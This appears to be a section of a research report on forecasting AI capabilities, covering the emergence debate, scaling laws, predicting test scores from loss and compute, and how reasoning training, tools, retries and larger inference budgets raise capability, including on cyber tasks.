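The danger may still grow suddenly even where Schaeffer and colleagues are right about the scoring, because many harmful projects are all-or-nothing. A recipe for a toxin that goes wrong at the ninth of ten steps produces no toxin, and an intruder who gets through most of a company's defenses may still leave without the data. If the steps in the table belong to an attack, the last column matters most to the victims. An attacker relying on the 80% model fails about nine times in ten, while one using the 95% model succeeds more often than not, although that model is only a little more reliable at each step.

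Results from AISI's simulated company network, described earlier, include both kinds of score. Mythos Preview completed only about 38% more steps on average than Claude Opus 4.6, but it was the first model to finish the attack. The owner of such a network would have gone from facing an attack that always failed to facing one that sometimes worked. Counting steps gave testers some warning of this change, which they would have missed if they had counted only completed attacks.

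Real projects rarely consist of ten independent steps, and an attacker who notices a failure can often try again. With one retry at every step, the chance of completing all ten rises from 11% to 66% for a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time, and from 0.1% to about 6% for one that succeeds 50% of the time. Retries therefore allow weaker models to become dangerous. A single very hard step can instead delay the danger. If a model is excellent at nine steps of a laboratory procedure but can't do the tenth, its average score is high, but the project still fails until a later model or a skilled human partner can do the missing step. The danger would then arrive suddenly even though the average had hardly changed.

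A developer therefore needs to score both partial credit and complete success. Partial credit can reveal progress before a model can finish a whole task. The rate of complete success is more directly related to the harm, but it may stay at zero until shortly before the harm becomes possible.

### A threshold that survives a change of scoring

Some changes still look sudden when researchers use smoother scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5 billion, 6 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They saved a copy of each model about every 43 billion tokens, gave the copies 12 tests, and plotted the scores against loss instead of model size.

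The three models' scores fell on nearly the same curve. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained more briefly scored about the same once their losses matched. On eight of the tests, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions, scores improved from the start. On the other four, they stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Those four were MMLU, a similar set of Chinese exams called C-Eval, and the school arithmetic problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese. Du and colleagues also trained 28 smaller models, with up to 6 billion parameters and on up to 500 billion tokens, and all stayed close to chance on these four tests.

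Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for MMLU and C-Eval with continuous scores. The probability that the models assigned to the correct answer also improved only after the loss fell below the threshold. The Brier score, where lower is better, began to improve earlier, but the researchers argued that this did not reflect any ability to identify the correct answers. On a question with four options, a model that assigns 100% probability to a random option has an expected Brier score of 1.5. A model that assigns 25% to each option scores 0.75, although it is no better at identifying the correct answer. Before the loss reached the threshold, the models scored no better than 0.75.

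This weakens part of Schaeffer and colleagues' case. A smooth curve under the Brier score may mean that a model is gradually learning the task, or only that it is becoming less confident in its guesses. The second explanation could account for some of LaMDA's smooth curves. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to check not only whether the score improves, but also whether it beats the score of someone who knows nothing.

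Du and colleagues proposed redefining an emergent ability as one that is absent from models with higher loss and present in models with lower loss. This definition doesn't tie the ability to a particular number of parameters, because a smaller model can reach the same loss with more data. It doesn't tie the ability exactly to an amount of training compute either, since Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher with the same compute.

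However, the scores climbed gradually after the threshold rather than leaping, so the graphs bend at the point where learning begins. The figure of 2.2 also depends on the researchers' own text and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), so another developer couldn't use it as a warning line. The researchers tested continuous scores on only two of the four tests and did not study very different architectures, such as mixture-of-experts models. They also say that further thresholds at larger scales are not guaranteed.

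### Sudden gains within a single training run

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. Part of the evidence comes from watching one model during training, which avoids having to compare a handful of models with large gaps between them.

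The best-known example involves induction heads, small components that help a model continue repeated patterns. If a passage contains "A B C" and later "A B", an induction head helps the model predict "C". Researchers tracked this ability by comparing the loss at the 500th token of a passage with the loss at the 50th, which shows how much the model gains from having more earlier text. In the models they studied, this gain rose abruptly between roughly 2.5 billion and 5 billion training tokens, just as the induction heads were forming. The overall loss curve showed only a small bump. Loss is a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot have produced the jump.

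In the same research, a small change to the architecture made induction heads easier to form. With this change, single-layer models developed an ability they otherwise never did, and deeper models developed it earlier.

*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) addresses the objection of Schaeffer and colleagues by using several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary in the model's output. These measures changed abruptly at the same time, which is hard to attribute to any one of them. However, the models were small, and a sudden change in vocabulary is very different from a sudden ability to do harm.

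Grokking is a stranger case, which researchers have seen mostly in small networks trained on puzzles such as arithmetic with remainders. The network soon memorizes its training examples but for a long time does no better than chance on new ones. After much more training, it abruptly starts getting the new ones right. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports this kind of transition across eight model sizes and links it to a change in the pattern of training updates. But Barez and colleagues describe how the mechanism that solves new problems grows gradually while the score on them stays flat. The score jumps once that mechanism takes over from memorization. A sudden change in what a model can do may therefore have a gradual cause that people would notice only by looking inside the model. Barez and colleagues warn that these experiments differ from ordinary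 language model training in the amount of data and the number of times the network sees it, and that nobody has shown that their numerical results carry over.

All of these changes happen during training, so they don't prove that a larger finished model will have abilities that a smaller one lacks. But they affect safety testing during a training run, because Barez and colleagues argue that tests of intermediate checkpoints give only limited assurance about the final model.

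Reinforcement learning may be especially prone to sudden gains. In this kind of post-training, a model attempts tasks and receives a reward, often only if the final result is correct. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyzes a simplified version in which a model trains on tasks of several lengths at once. The model masters the short tasks first. If tasks of the next length are much harder, the reward for them stays near zero for a long time, then rises quickly to almost its maximum. While that reward is near zero, practice on the short tasks keeps improving skills that the longer ones require.

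The ten-step example helps explain why. At a 50% success rate for each step, about one attempt in a thousand earns a reward, so the model has almost nothing to learn from. At 80%, about one attempt in nine does. Schaeffer and colleagues studied models that had already finished training, so they could treat the all-or-nothing score as a distortion the researcher added afterward. Here the model learns from that score, so the score can change how fast the underlying skill improves. A graph of partial credit might look smoother, but it could still turn sharply upward once rewards became common.

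This result is a theorem about an idealized model, so it shows how a sudden gain could happen but not how often one does in commercial systems. It also depends on a large gap in difficulty, so a developer who included tasks of intermediate length would expect steadier progress. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, considers emergence separately in reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning, and describes these models as moving from carrying out procedures to planning strategy.

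*From Approximation to Emergence* suggests testing a claim that an ability has emerged by checking whether the jump still appears with a different scoring method, with a different prompt, and when easy and hard questions are examined separately. Identifying a new mechanism inside the model strengthens the claim. The jump in GPT-3's arithmetic disappears when the scoring method changes, but the jump for induction heads remains and has a known mechanism.

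### The dispute over the word "emergence"

Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, think most of this debate misuses the word "emergence". In physics and the study of complex systems, behavior is emergent when a simpler description of it works and the details underneath can be ignored. For example, an engineer can predict how water flows through a pipe from its mass and pressure without tracking individual molecules. Emergence in this sense has little to do with surprise and doesn't have to be abrupt.

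Krakauer and colleagues would therefore reserve the term for cases where a model performs a task well because it has formed new, simplified internal representations. They list five kinds of evidence and expect to see at least some of them: a new internal organization as the system grows, a rapid change from one organization to another, compressed representations that the model uses, new basic building blocks for encoding regularities, and the use of abilities from one task on others. A jump in a test score is not enough by itself, but a gradual improvement could qualify if the model had replaced memorized sums with a general method of adding. Some networks that grokked arithmetic come close to this, since researchers found that they had learned a compact method based on trigonometric identities.

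Krakauer and colleagues also distinguish emergent capability from emergent intelligence, which they describe as using a few simplified ideas to solve a broad range of problems. A pocket calculator is very capable, but it can't adapt one of its functions to a new kind of problem by analogy. They consider emergent intelligence unproven in language models and think the models show emergent capability at best.

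In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, the philosopher Havlík (2025) defends the broader claim based on how networks learn. Each artificial neuron does simple arithmetic, but the network as a whole is nonlinear, and in practice nobody can predict its abilities by studying neurons one at a time. Havlík concludes that these abilities are emergent in the same sense as phenomena in physics and biology, and that people who argue about scores miss this. As evidence of how sensitive networks are, he cites an experiment in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ had as much effect as choosing all the starting weights again.

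That experiment shows that a tiny change can lead to a different network, but different networks may still have the same abilities. Barez and colleagues describe a study that repeated training from different random starting points and found that abilities generally appeared at similar stages, although a few runs differed substantially. So the individual weights may be unpredictable while the abilities are fairly regular. Havlík argues more convincingly that someone could know how each neuron works without knowing what the whole network can do.

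Neither definition separates dangerous abilities from harmless ones. A model that recited a memorized method for making a nerve agent would fail Krakauer and colleagues' test but could still help someone kill people. Their distinction matters more once a defense is in place. If the authorities restricted an ingredient, the memorized method would stop working, but a model that had learned the underlying chemistry might find a substitute.

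## Can the scale at which a capability appears be predicted?

An abrupt change can be predictable. Water boils suddenly, but at a known temperature. Similarly, a developer who knew that models begin to complete whole cyberattacks at 10²⁷ FLOP of training compute could prepare before using that much. A gradual improvement can be hard to predict if its speed is unknown.

Predicting an ability from training compute takes three steps. A forecaster estimates the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute, then the test score that corresponds to that loss, and then what people could do in the real world with a model that scores that well. Each step adds its own errors to the forecast.

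### From compute to loss to ability

The first step is the most reliable, because loss falls along the smooth curves that Kaplan and colleagues and Hoffmann and colleagues measured. But finding the right curve takes care, especially when working from small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained models with 4 million to 34 million parameters to predict the loss of models with up to 268 million. The result depended mostly on hyperparameters, the settings a developer chooses before training, such as how large a correction to make at each step. When the researchers tried only 4 combinations of settings at each model size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 combinations, the curve appeared but predicted the larger models poorly, and it predicted them well only with 256.

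Small models are especially sensitive to these settings. About 8% of randomly chosen combinations brought a 4-million-parameter model close to its best loss, compared with 28% for a 134-million-parameter model. A forecaster who tunes the small models badly may therefore mistake the effect of poor settings for an effect of size.

Even careful tuning didn't make long-range forecasts reliable. Loss levels off toward a floor (the E in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula), which is hard to estimate from models whose loss is far above it. When Lourie and colleagues fitted the curve to separate samples of training runs, the curves agreed near the sizes they had trained but diverged at larger ones. They also compared two versions of the transformer, the architecture behind most language models. Which version looked better at very large sizes depended on whether they assumed both had the same floor.

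The second step, predicting test scores from loss, works best when the training data stays the same. Models with equal loss tend to have equal abilities if they learned from the same data, as Du and colleagues' three models did. Lourie and colleagues warn that this relationship fails when the data changes. For example, adding more computer code to the training data might make a model better at hacking without lowering its loss. Lourie and colleagues also cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks improved predictably with scale.

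There is no formula for the third step, and most forecasting research stops at the test score without attempting it. What people can do with a model depends on their resources, the defenses they face and the software around the model. This software, called a scaffold, makes a large difference even within a test. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold, and it scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked version of SWE-bench. The best public scaffold known to use the same model scored 62.2%. Someone who had predicted the model's loss perfectly could still have been wrong about its score by nearly 30 points.

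### Why test scores are less predictable than loss

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in 2023 that all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden. They and six other researchers then examined why scores are hard to predict, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024). They gave twelve multiple choice tests to five families of models, each a set that one developer trained in much the same way, usually in several sizes. For each question, they measured how closely the score followed training compute at each stage of the marking.

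Scoring a multiple-choice question starts with the probability that the model assigns to the right answer, out of everything it could write next. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute for about 90% of the questions. The next step keeps only the listed options and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1, which reduced the share of questions with a correlation above 0.75 to about 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

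Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong answers as well as how much it gives the right one. Suppose a model assigns 40% probability to the right answer on a question with four options. It answers correctly if each wrong option has 20%, but incorrectly if one of them has the full 60%. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that these effects don't cancel out over many questions, because moving probability from one wrong option to another may or may not change the score, depending on how close each option was to having the highest probability.

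The Brier score, which had turned some apparent jumps into smooth curves in 2023, did not restore the link between scores and compute. A score can therefore change smoothly and still be hard to predict. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest forecasting the probability of every wrong option separately. They found that the probabilities on right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows, a pattern forecasters can use. But among questions where models assigned the same probability to the right answer, the probability on wrong answers varied by several orders of magnitude.

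This explanation covers only multiple-choice tests. A model attacking a network has no list of options, although it can also fail by taking a plausible but wrong action instead of the right one.

### Predicting one test from others

One way around the problem is to predict a model's score on a difficult test from its scores on easier ones. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on eight common benchmarks, covering subjects such as general knowledge, arithmetic and programming. Models that did well on one benchmark usually did well on the others. A single combined score captured nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three captured about 97%.

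Within a family, the main combined score rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. Some families got more ability than others from the same compute. With one combined score S in place of the three that the researchers used, the method comes down to two equations:

S ≈ a + b log C

ln(p / (1 − p)) ≈ c + dS

C is training compute, and p is the success rate on the task to be predicted. The values of a and b differ between model families, while c and d are the same for all. The left side of the second equation is the log-odds of success, which is zero when p is 50%, negative below that and positive above it. Using log-odds instead of p turns an S-shaped curve into a straight line. Because all families share the second equation, a forecaster can fit that line to dozens of models, rather than the three to five that a single family usually offers.

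To test the method, Ruan and colleagues fitted the equations to 47 models trained with at most 8.4 × 10²² FLOP and predicted the scores of 30 models trained with more. The test included four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The weaker models' results predicted where the stronger ones would start to succeed, and were much more accurate than a curve based on training compute. For the two arithmetic tasks, the researchers had to lower the compute limit to a quarter of the usual value because too many of the smaller models already had near-perfect scores.

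They also published their equations in May 2024 and checked them about four months later against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B. The new models followed the predicted curves well. This is stronger evidence than a good fit to old data, because nobody could have adjusted the equations to suit models that did not yet exist. The same approach used the results of weaker models to predict GPT-4's results on tests of agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps).

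But the method requires the new model's combined score. Once a model exists, testers can measure that score and use it to estimate how the model will do on a harder test. Before then, they have to work out the score from compute, using the values of a and b for the model's family, and nobody knows those values for a new family with better algorithms. Pimpale and colleagues note that reusing an old family's values would underestimate future models. The method is therefore better at predicting which abilities go together than how much compute the next design will need.

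### Using fine-tuning to reveal an ability early

Ruan and colleagues' equations also need some models that score at least slightly above chance, because otherwise there is no upward trend to extend. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) found a way to forecast some abilities even when every existing model is only guessing. They fine-tuned small models, or trained them further on examples of a particular task. The fine-tuned models began to succeed at a higher loss than ordinary ones, so the ability appeared in weaker models. With more examples, it appeared in even weaker models.

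They described this shift with the equation

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

Here D is the number of training examples, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants (C is not compute here). To predict when an ordinary model will gain the ability, a forecaster extrapolates the curve down to a D equal to the handful of examples a user would put in a prompt.

Snell and colleagues tried this on the open OpenLLaMA models. They fine-tuned saved copies of the 3-billion-parameter model and predicted when the 7-billion and 13-billion versions would do better than guessing. On all four tests, the prediction was within 0.1 nats of the true loss (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). They then discarded the most advanced copies to see how early they could have made a successful prediction. On MMLU, they could do so using models trained with 4.3 times less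 compute than the first model that beat guessing. The figure was 3.9 times for GSM8K, but only 2.3 for a grammar test and 1.9 for common-sense questions. The GSM8K result is a little uncertain because one attempt failed between two that succeeded.

Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used in large training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a factor of 4.3 would give about 19 months of warning and a factor of 1.9 about 8 months. A developer who increased compute tenfold in one step would pass the predicted point without training the models that could have given the warning. Snell and colleagues contrast their factor of four with OpenAI's predictions of some GPT-4 scores from models that used 1,000 times less compute. Those predictions covered only abilities that the smaller models had already begun to show.

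They also made a forecast they could not check. On APPS, a set of hard programming problems, even the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model solved only 0.16%. They predicted that a larger model trained on the same data would begin to succeed at about 325 billion parameters, with a likely range of 250 billion to 500 billion. The difference in loss between models with 70 billion and 325 billion parameters is only about 0.15 nats, so an error of 0.1 nats, which they counted as a success in the earlier tests, could mean a large error in the predicted model size.

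Snell and colleagues also compared two OpenLLaMA series that differed only in their training data. The second series began to beat random guessing on MMLU at a higher loss than the first, and the method predicted this order correctly. The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on how models are built, and a forecast is out of date once developers find a better way to build them.

The method would be harder to use for dangerous abilities, because testers would need many examples of the dangerous task and would have to train models to do it. Snell and colleagues also expect that fine-tuning may work less well for agents, which have to combine many skills in one task.

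### Forecasting agents by release date

Pimpale and colleagues compared six methods for predicting the best score that any agent would reach by a given date. Each method used either training compute or release date as its input. Some predicted the test score directly, while others first predicted a general measure of ability, either a combined benchmark score like Ruan and colleagues' or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers tried the methods on 38 models and six benchmarks, each time fitting to older models and predicting the scores of newer ones.

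The table gives the typical error for the leading models, in percentage points:

| General measure used on the way | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Combined benchmark score | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The most accurate method started from the release date and did not use compute. Later releases have usually had more compute and better algorithms, and the date reflects both. The compute figures also covered only pre-training, so they missed anything gained in post-training. The differences between methods may be partly due to chance, because there were few leading models and some test periods lasted only two months.

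Pimpale and colleagues based their forecasts of agents on the date and the Chatbot Arena rating because developers no longer published the training compute of most leading models. In February 2025, they predicted that by January 2026 the best agents would score 87% on SWE-bench Verified and 66% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks. They predicted 54% and 55% for agents with only a simple scaffold (the software around the model). They also expected carefully built agents to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified around March 2026, and agents with the simple scaffold to do so almost two years later, in January 2028.

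They were much less sure about AI research. On RE-Bench, a set of research engineering tasks, their best guess was that agents would match human experts around December 2026, but their 95% interval ran from August 2025 to May 2033. They also warned that progress might be faster than all these forecasts, because most of the models they used predated training models to reason at length before answering, which takes more inference compute (computation spent when a trained model runs).

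### How small errors in low scores grow

Forecasts are most useful as warnings while models still fail nearly every task in a test, but they are also least reliable then. Suppose a model trained with 10²³ FLOP completes 1% of a set of attack tasks, and a model from the same family trained with 10²⁵ FLOP completes 4%. A forecaster wants to know how much training compute a model would need to complete half of them.

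The log-odds of the first score are ln(0.01/0.99), or −4.60, and those of the second are ln(0.04/0.96), or −3.18. Compute rose by a factor of 100, so the log-odds rose by 0.71 for each factor of ten. They have to rise by another 3.18 to reach zero, where the success rate is 50%. That takes 3.18/0.71, or about 4.5, further factors of ten, so the forecast is 10²⁹·⁵ FLOP. Small changes in either score give very different answers:

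| Score at 10²³ FLOP | Score at 10²⁵ FLOP | Predicted compute for 50% success (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 10²⁹·⁵ |
| 1% | 6% | 10²⁸ |
| 2% | 4% | 10³³·⁹ |

If the second score is 6% instead of 4%, the estimate falls by a factor of about 30, from roughly 8,000 times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B to roughly 250 times. On a test with 100 tasks, that difference is two tasks, which could easily be luck. One extra success for the smaller model has an even larger effect, because it flattens the line enough to raise the estimate by a factor of more than 10,000.

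With a longer test of 10,000 tasks, a typical chance error in either score would move the estimate by only about a factor of two. But more tasks can't show whether the line stays straight over the next four or five factors of ten. This example also has only two models to support its line, whereas Ruan and colleagues had dozens to support theirs. A forecast with a 30-fold error could not help a lawmaker choose between the 10²⁵ threshold in European Union law and the 10²⁶ that Anderljung and colleagues suggested, because the two differ by only a factor of ten.

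### General and cyber trends in 2026

Forecasts of general ability are usually more reliable than forecasts of a single skill, because gains and setbacks on particular tests partly cancel out. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organization Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one score for each model. Globaia, a site that charts the index, explains that the method estimates each benchmark's difficulty using models tested on several benchmarks. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch recalculates the whole index when it adds models and benchmarks, which can change old scores by a few points.

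Epoch AI estimates that the best score on the index grew by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterward. Its later analysis finds that the best score has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. Extending the earlier trend would have produced forecasts that were much too low, although the later trend would have given good forecasts into 2026.

Progress on cyber tasks was less regular. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the cyber tasks models could complete by themselves was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had revised this to 4.7 months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* gives a similar figure for software engineering, 4.2 months, from METR, an organization that measures the length of tasks AI can complete. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded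 both of AISI's trends. AISI said it was unclear whether they marked the start of a new, faster trend.

Both findings can be true. An index that covers many subjects will hardly change if models improve sharply in only one. Task length can also grow quickly when reliability improves only a little, for the same reason as in the earlier ten-step example. If a model succeeds at each step 99% of the time, it has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps. Halving the error rate, to 0.5% per step, doubles that length to about 138 steps.

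The two measures also use different scales. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's task lengths before looking for changes in the speed of progress, so that steady doubling appears as a straight line. If cyber task lengths double every 4.7 months, a model that can complete tasks twice as long as the trend predicts is 4.7 months ahead of schedule. On Epoch's index, 4.7 months of progress is worth about 5.5 points, while Epoch's 90% range for o1-mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, is about 5 points wide. Even if a model were 4.7 months ahead in every subject, its lead could be hard to distinguish from measurement error on the index.

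Mythos Preview was ahead of trend on AISI's cyber tasks, while the leading models as a group stayed close to Epoch's general trend. The group's steady progress doesn't establish Mythos Preview's own general ability. The cyber result matters more to a company that runs a power grid, and a forecast based on the general index would have given the company little warning. A forecast based on release dates could also have missed the improvement between two versions of Mythos Preview. Security Boulevard's *Beyond Moore’s Law* (2026) warns that organizations that update their threat assessments only when a major model comes out may be following the wrong schedule.

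These trends compare newer models with older ones, so none of them measures the effect of size. Epoch's figures suggest that design mattered a great deal. Since September 2024, models without reasoning training have improved by 6 points a year, compared with 14 for the leading models overall. Epoch also notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and a greater focus on reinforcement learning.

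To separate the effects of size from those of design, researchers would need to know how much compute each model's training used. Anthropic and OpenAI have not published those figures for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and training compute is generally not public for closed models released in 2026. Outsiders can estimate when models will reach a given score, but not how much of the improvement in these models came from additional training compute.

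## Which design choices add capability without a larger training run?

Two models trained with the same amount of compute can differ greatly in what they can do. After pre-training, a developer can train a model to reason, let it write at length before answering, connect it to tools, give it a memory, or run several copies together. Most of these changes take much less compute than pre-training, and anyone who can use the finished model can make some of them.

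### Compute-equivalent gain

It's hard to compare these changes by test scores, because five points on a math exam may not mean the same as five points on a hacking test. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, converted the improvements into a common unit called compute-equivalent gain. This is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to produce the same improvement:

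compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Here C is the training compute of the improved model, and C′ is the training compute a model of the same family would need to match it without the improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP scores 40% on a test, and a web browser raises its score to 55%. If a model without a browser would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 55%, the browser's compute-equivalent gain is 5.

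Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound on the gain. For example, Toolformer is a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on tests of facts, math and dates, although GPT-3 took about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain on those tests was more than 20.

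| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Extra training, as a share of the original | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, math and dates | About 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Looking up similar text while predicting | Over 43 on one dataset, lower on others | Under 3.3% | Under 1.1 times |
| Prompting the model to think step by step | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
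| An agent scaffold (LATS) | Over 10 on a coding test | None | About 80 times |
| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a math test | About 0.05% | 200 times |
| Training to follow instructions (InstructGPT) | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many other tests | About 0.3% | Unchanged |

Expressing gains as equivalent increases in training compute can be misleading, as the figure for InstructGPT shows. Predicting internet text is a very inefficient way to learn to follow instructions, so a small amount of direct training on that task appears equivalent to an enormous amount of pre-training. The unit also ignores breadth, since a larger training run tends to improve a model at almost everything, while a calculator helps only with arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues didn't have much confidence in any single estimate, but they estimated that most of the techniques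 they studied were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute.

### Training models to reason

OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, was the first widely known model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates the compute-equivalent gain from this change. Epoch AI fitted a curve relating the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their test scores, then used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. On the GPQA Diamond science questions, it would need about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o, which was probably the model OpenAI started from. Across several tests and models, including Anthropic's Claude, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central value of about 10. The reasoning training itself probably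 added less than 20% to training compute.

That tenfold gain reflects both better training and longer output. Users can turn off Claude 3.7 Sonnet's extended thinking, which makes it possible to separate the two effects. Epoch AI compared the model with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed about half the gain to training and half to longer reasoning. This split probably overstates the effect of training. Even with extended thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which may account for some of the gain attributed to training.

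Reasoning models improved on about 90% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined, but they did little better at writing fiction or guessing where a photograph was taken. They improved most in subjects such as math, where a computer can easily check an answer and reward the model for getting it right. Such questions are much more common in benchmarks than in ordinary work, so benchmarks may exaggerate how broad the improvement is.

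A bigger pre-training run still raises what reasoning training and other post-training can achieve. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimated roughly the best scores that models reach after post-training at each level of pre-training compute. These scores rose steadily with compute, even though larger models sometimes did worse than smaller ones before post-training. But pre-training compute is a poor guide to how individual models rank, because some get much more post-training than others. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on scaling up the post-training of a smaller model.

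Outsiders are unlikely to learn about such a change before release, and may not learn the details afterward. Epoch AI had to guess which model o1 came from, and thought that o3, a later reasoning model, might have come from GPT-4.1 instead of GPT-4o. It also had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only reasoning training added.

*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) describes a way for much larger gains to build up unseen inside a company. Its example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. The developers let the network search through thousands of possible moves, trained it to predict the results of that search, and repeated the process with the improved network. After 40 days, the program was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. The best human players are rated in the low 3,000s.

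A company might do the same with a language model by training it to give directly the answers it previously reached through long reasoning. Developers also use this technique, called distillation, to transfer abilities from large models to small ones. Ord is unsure whether the process would work and thinks the improvements might soon stop. If it did work, a company could have a far more capable model than any it had released, and nobody outside the company could test it.

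### Repeated attempts

A user can also get more out of a finished model by spending more inference compute, for example by asking it to try again. Suppose a model's attempts to break into a computer succeed 2% of the time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 in a row all fail is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

If a model has a 2% chance of breaking into a computer on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once is 18% with 10 attempts and 98% with 200. Allowing more attempts puts the computer's owner in much more danger, even though the model itself hasn't improved.

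The attempts may not be independent, though. A 2% success rate could mean that the model can always break into 2% of computers and never into the rest, so it would still break into only 2% of them after 100 attempts on each. If instead half the computers are immune and each attempt on the others has a 4% chance of success, the model would break into about 49% of all the computers after 100 attempts on each.

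The user also has to know which attempt worked. An intruder finds out immediately, but someone with 100 recipes for a nerve agent, two of which would work, can't tell which two, and a recipe picked at random still has a 2% chance of working. An imperfect test helps only up to a point. If it approves every good recipe and 5% of the bad ones, it will approve an average of two good recipes and about five bad ones out of 100, so an approved recipe has a 29% chance of working. Generating 10,000 recipes doesn't improve that chance, because the numbers of good and bad approved recipes grow in proportion.

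Voting among the answers has a similar limit. If a model's most common answer is wrong, more votes only make that answer more likely to win. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) cites experiments in which failures kept falling as attempts increased, as long as a perfect checker picked out the correct answer. The gains leveled off when the answer was chosen by voting or by a model that scored the answers.

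Repeated attempts should help more with cyberattacks than with biological weapons, because testing a biological protocol takes a laboratory, materials and possibly weeks of work. But cyberattackers can't always retry freely, since a failed break-in may alert the defenders.

### Longer budgets

McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, measured the effect of larger inference budgets for AISI. On five tests, they gave six models from OpenAI and Anthropic far more tokens than testers usually allow and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. The table shows how much the average score rose between the usual limit and the new one:

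| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a computer's command line) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
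| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the two software tests were small partly because testers already allow millions of tokens for them. HealthBench scores, by contrast, leveled off within 16,000 tokens, and allowing hundreds of times as many hardly helped. The FrontierMath result is uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models.

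The researchers also tested how much it helps a model to know whether its answer is right. On Humanity's Last Exam, models that were told after each submission whether it was correct improved by 25.2 points between their first answer and their best. Models without this feedback improved by 9.3 points. Even that smaller gain is probably more than an ordinary user would get, because the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct, and a user who can't recognize the correct answer might choose the wrong one.

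Larger token budgets let models complete much longer cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the leading models, this rose from about 2 hours to about 14 when the budget grew from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task. At the doubling time of 4.7 months that AISI had estimated with the smaller budget, a sevenfold increase from new models would take about 13 months.

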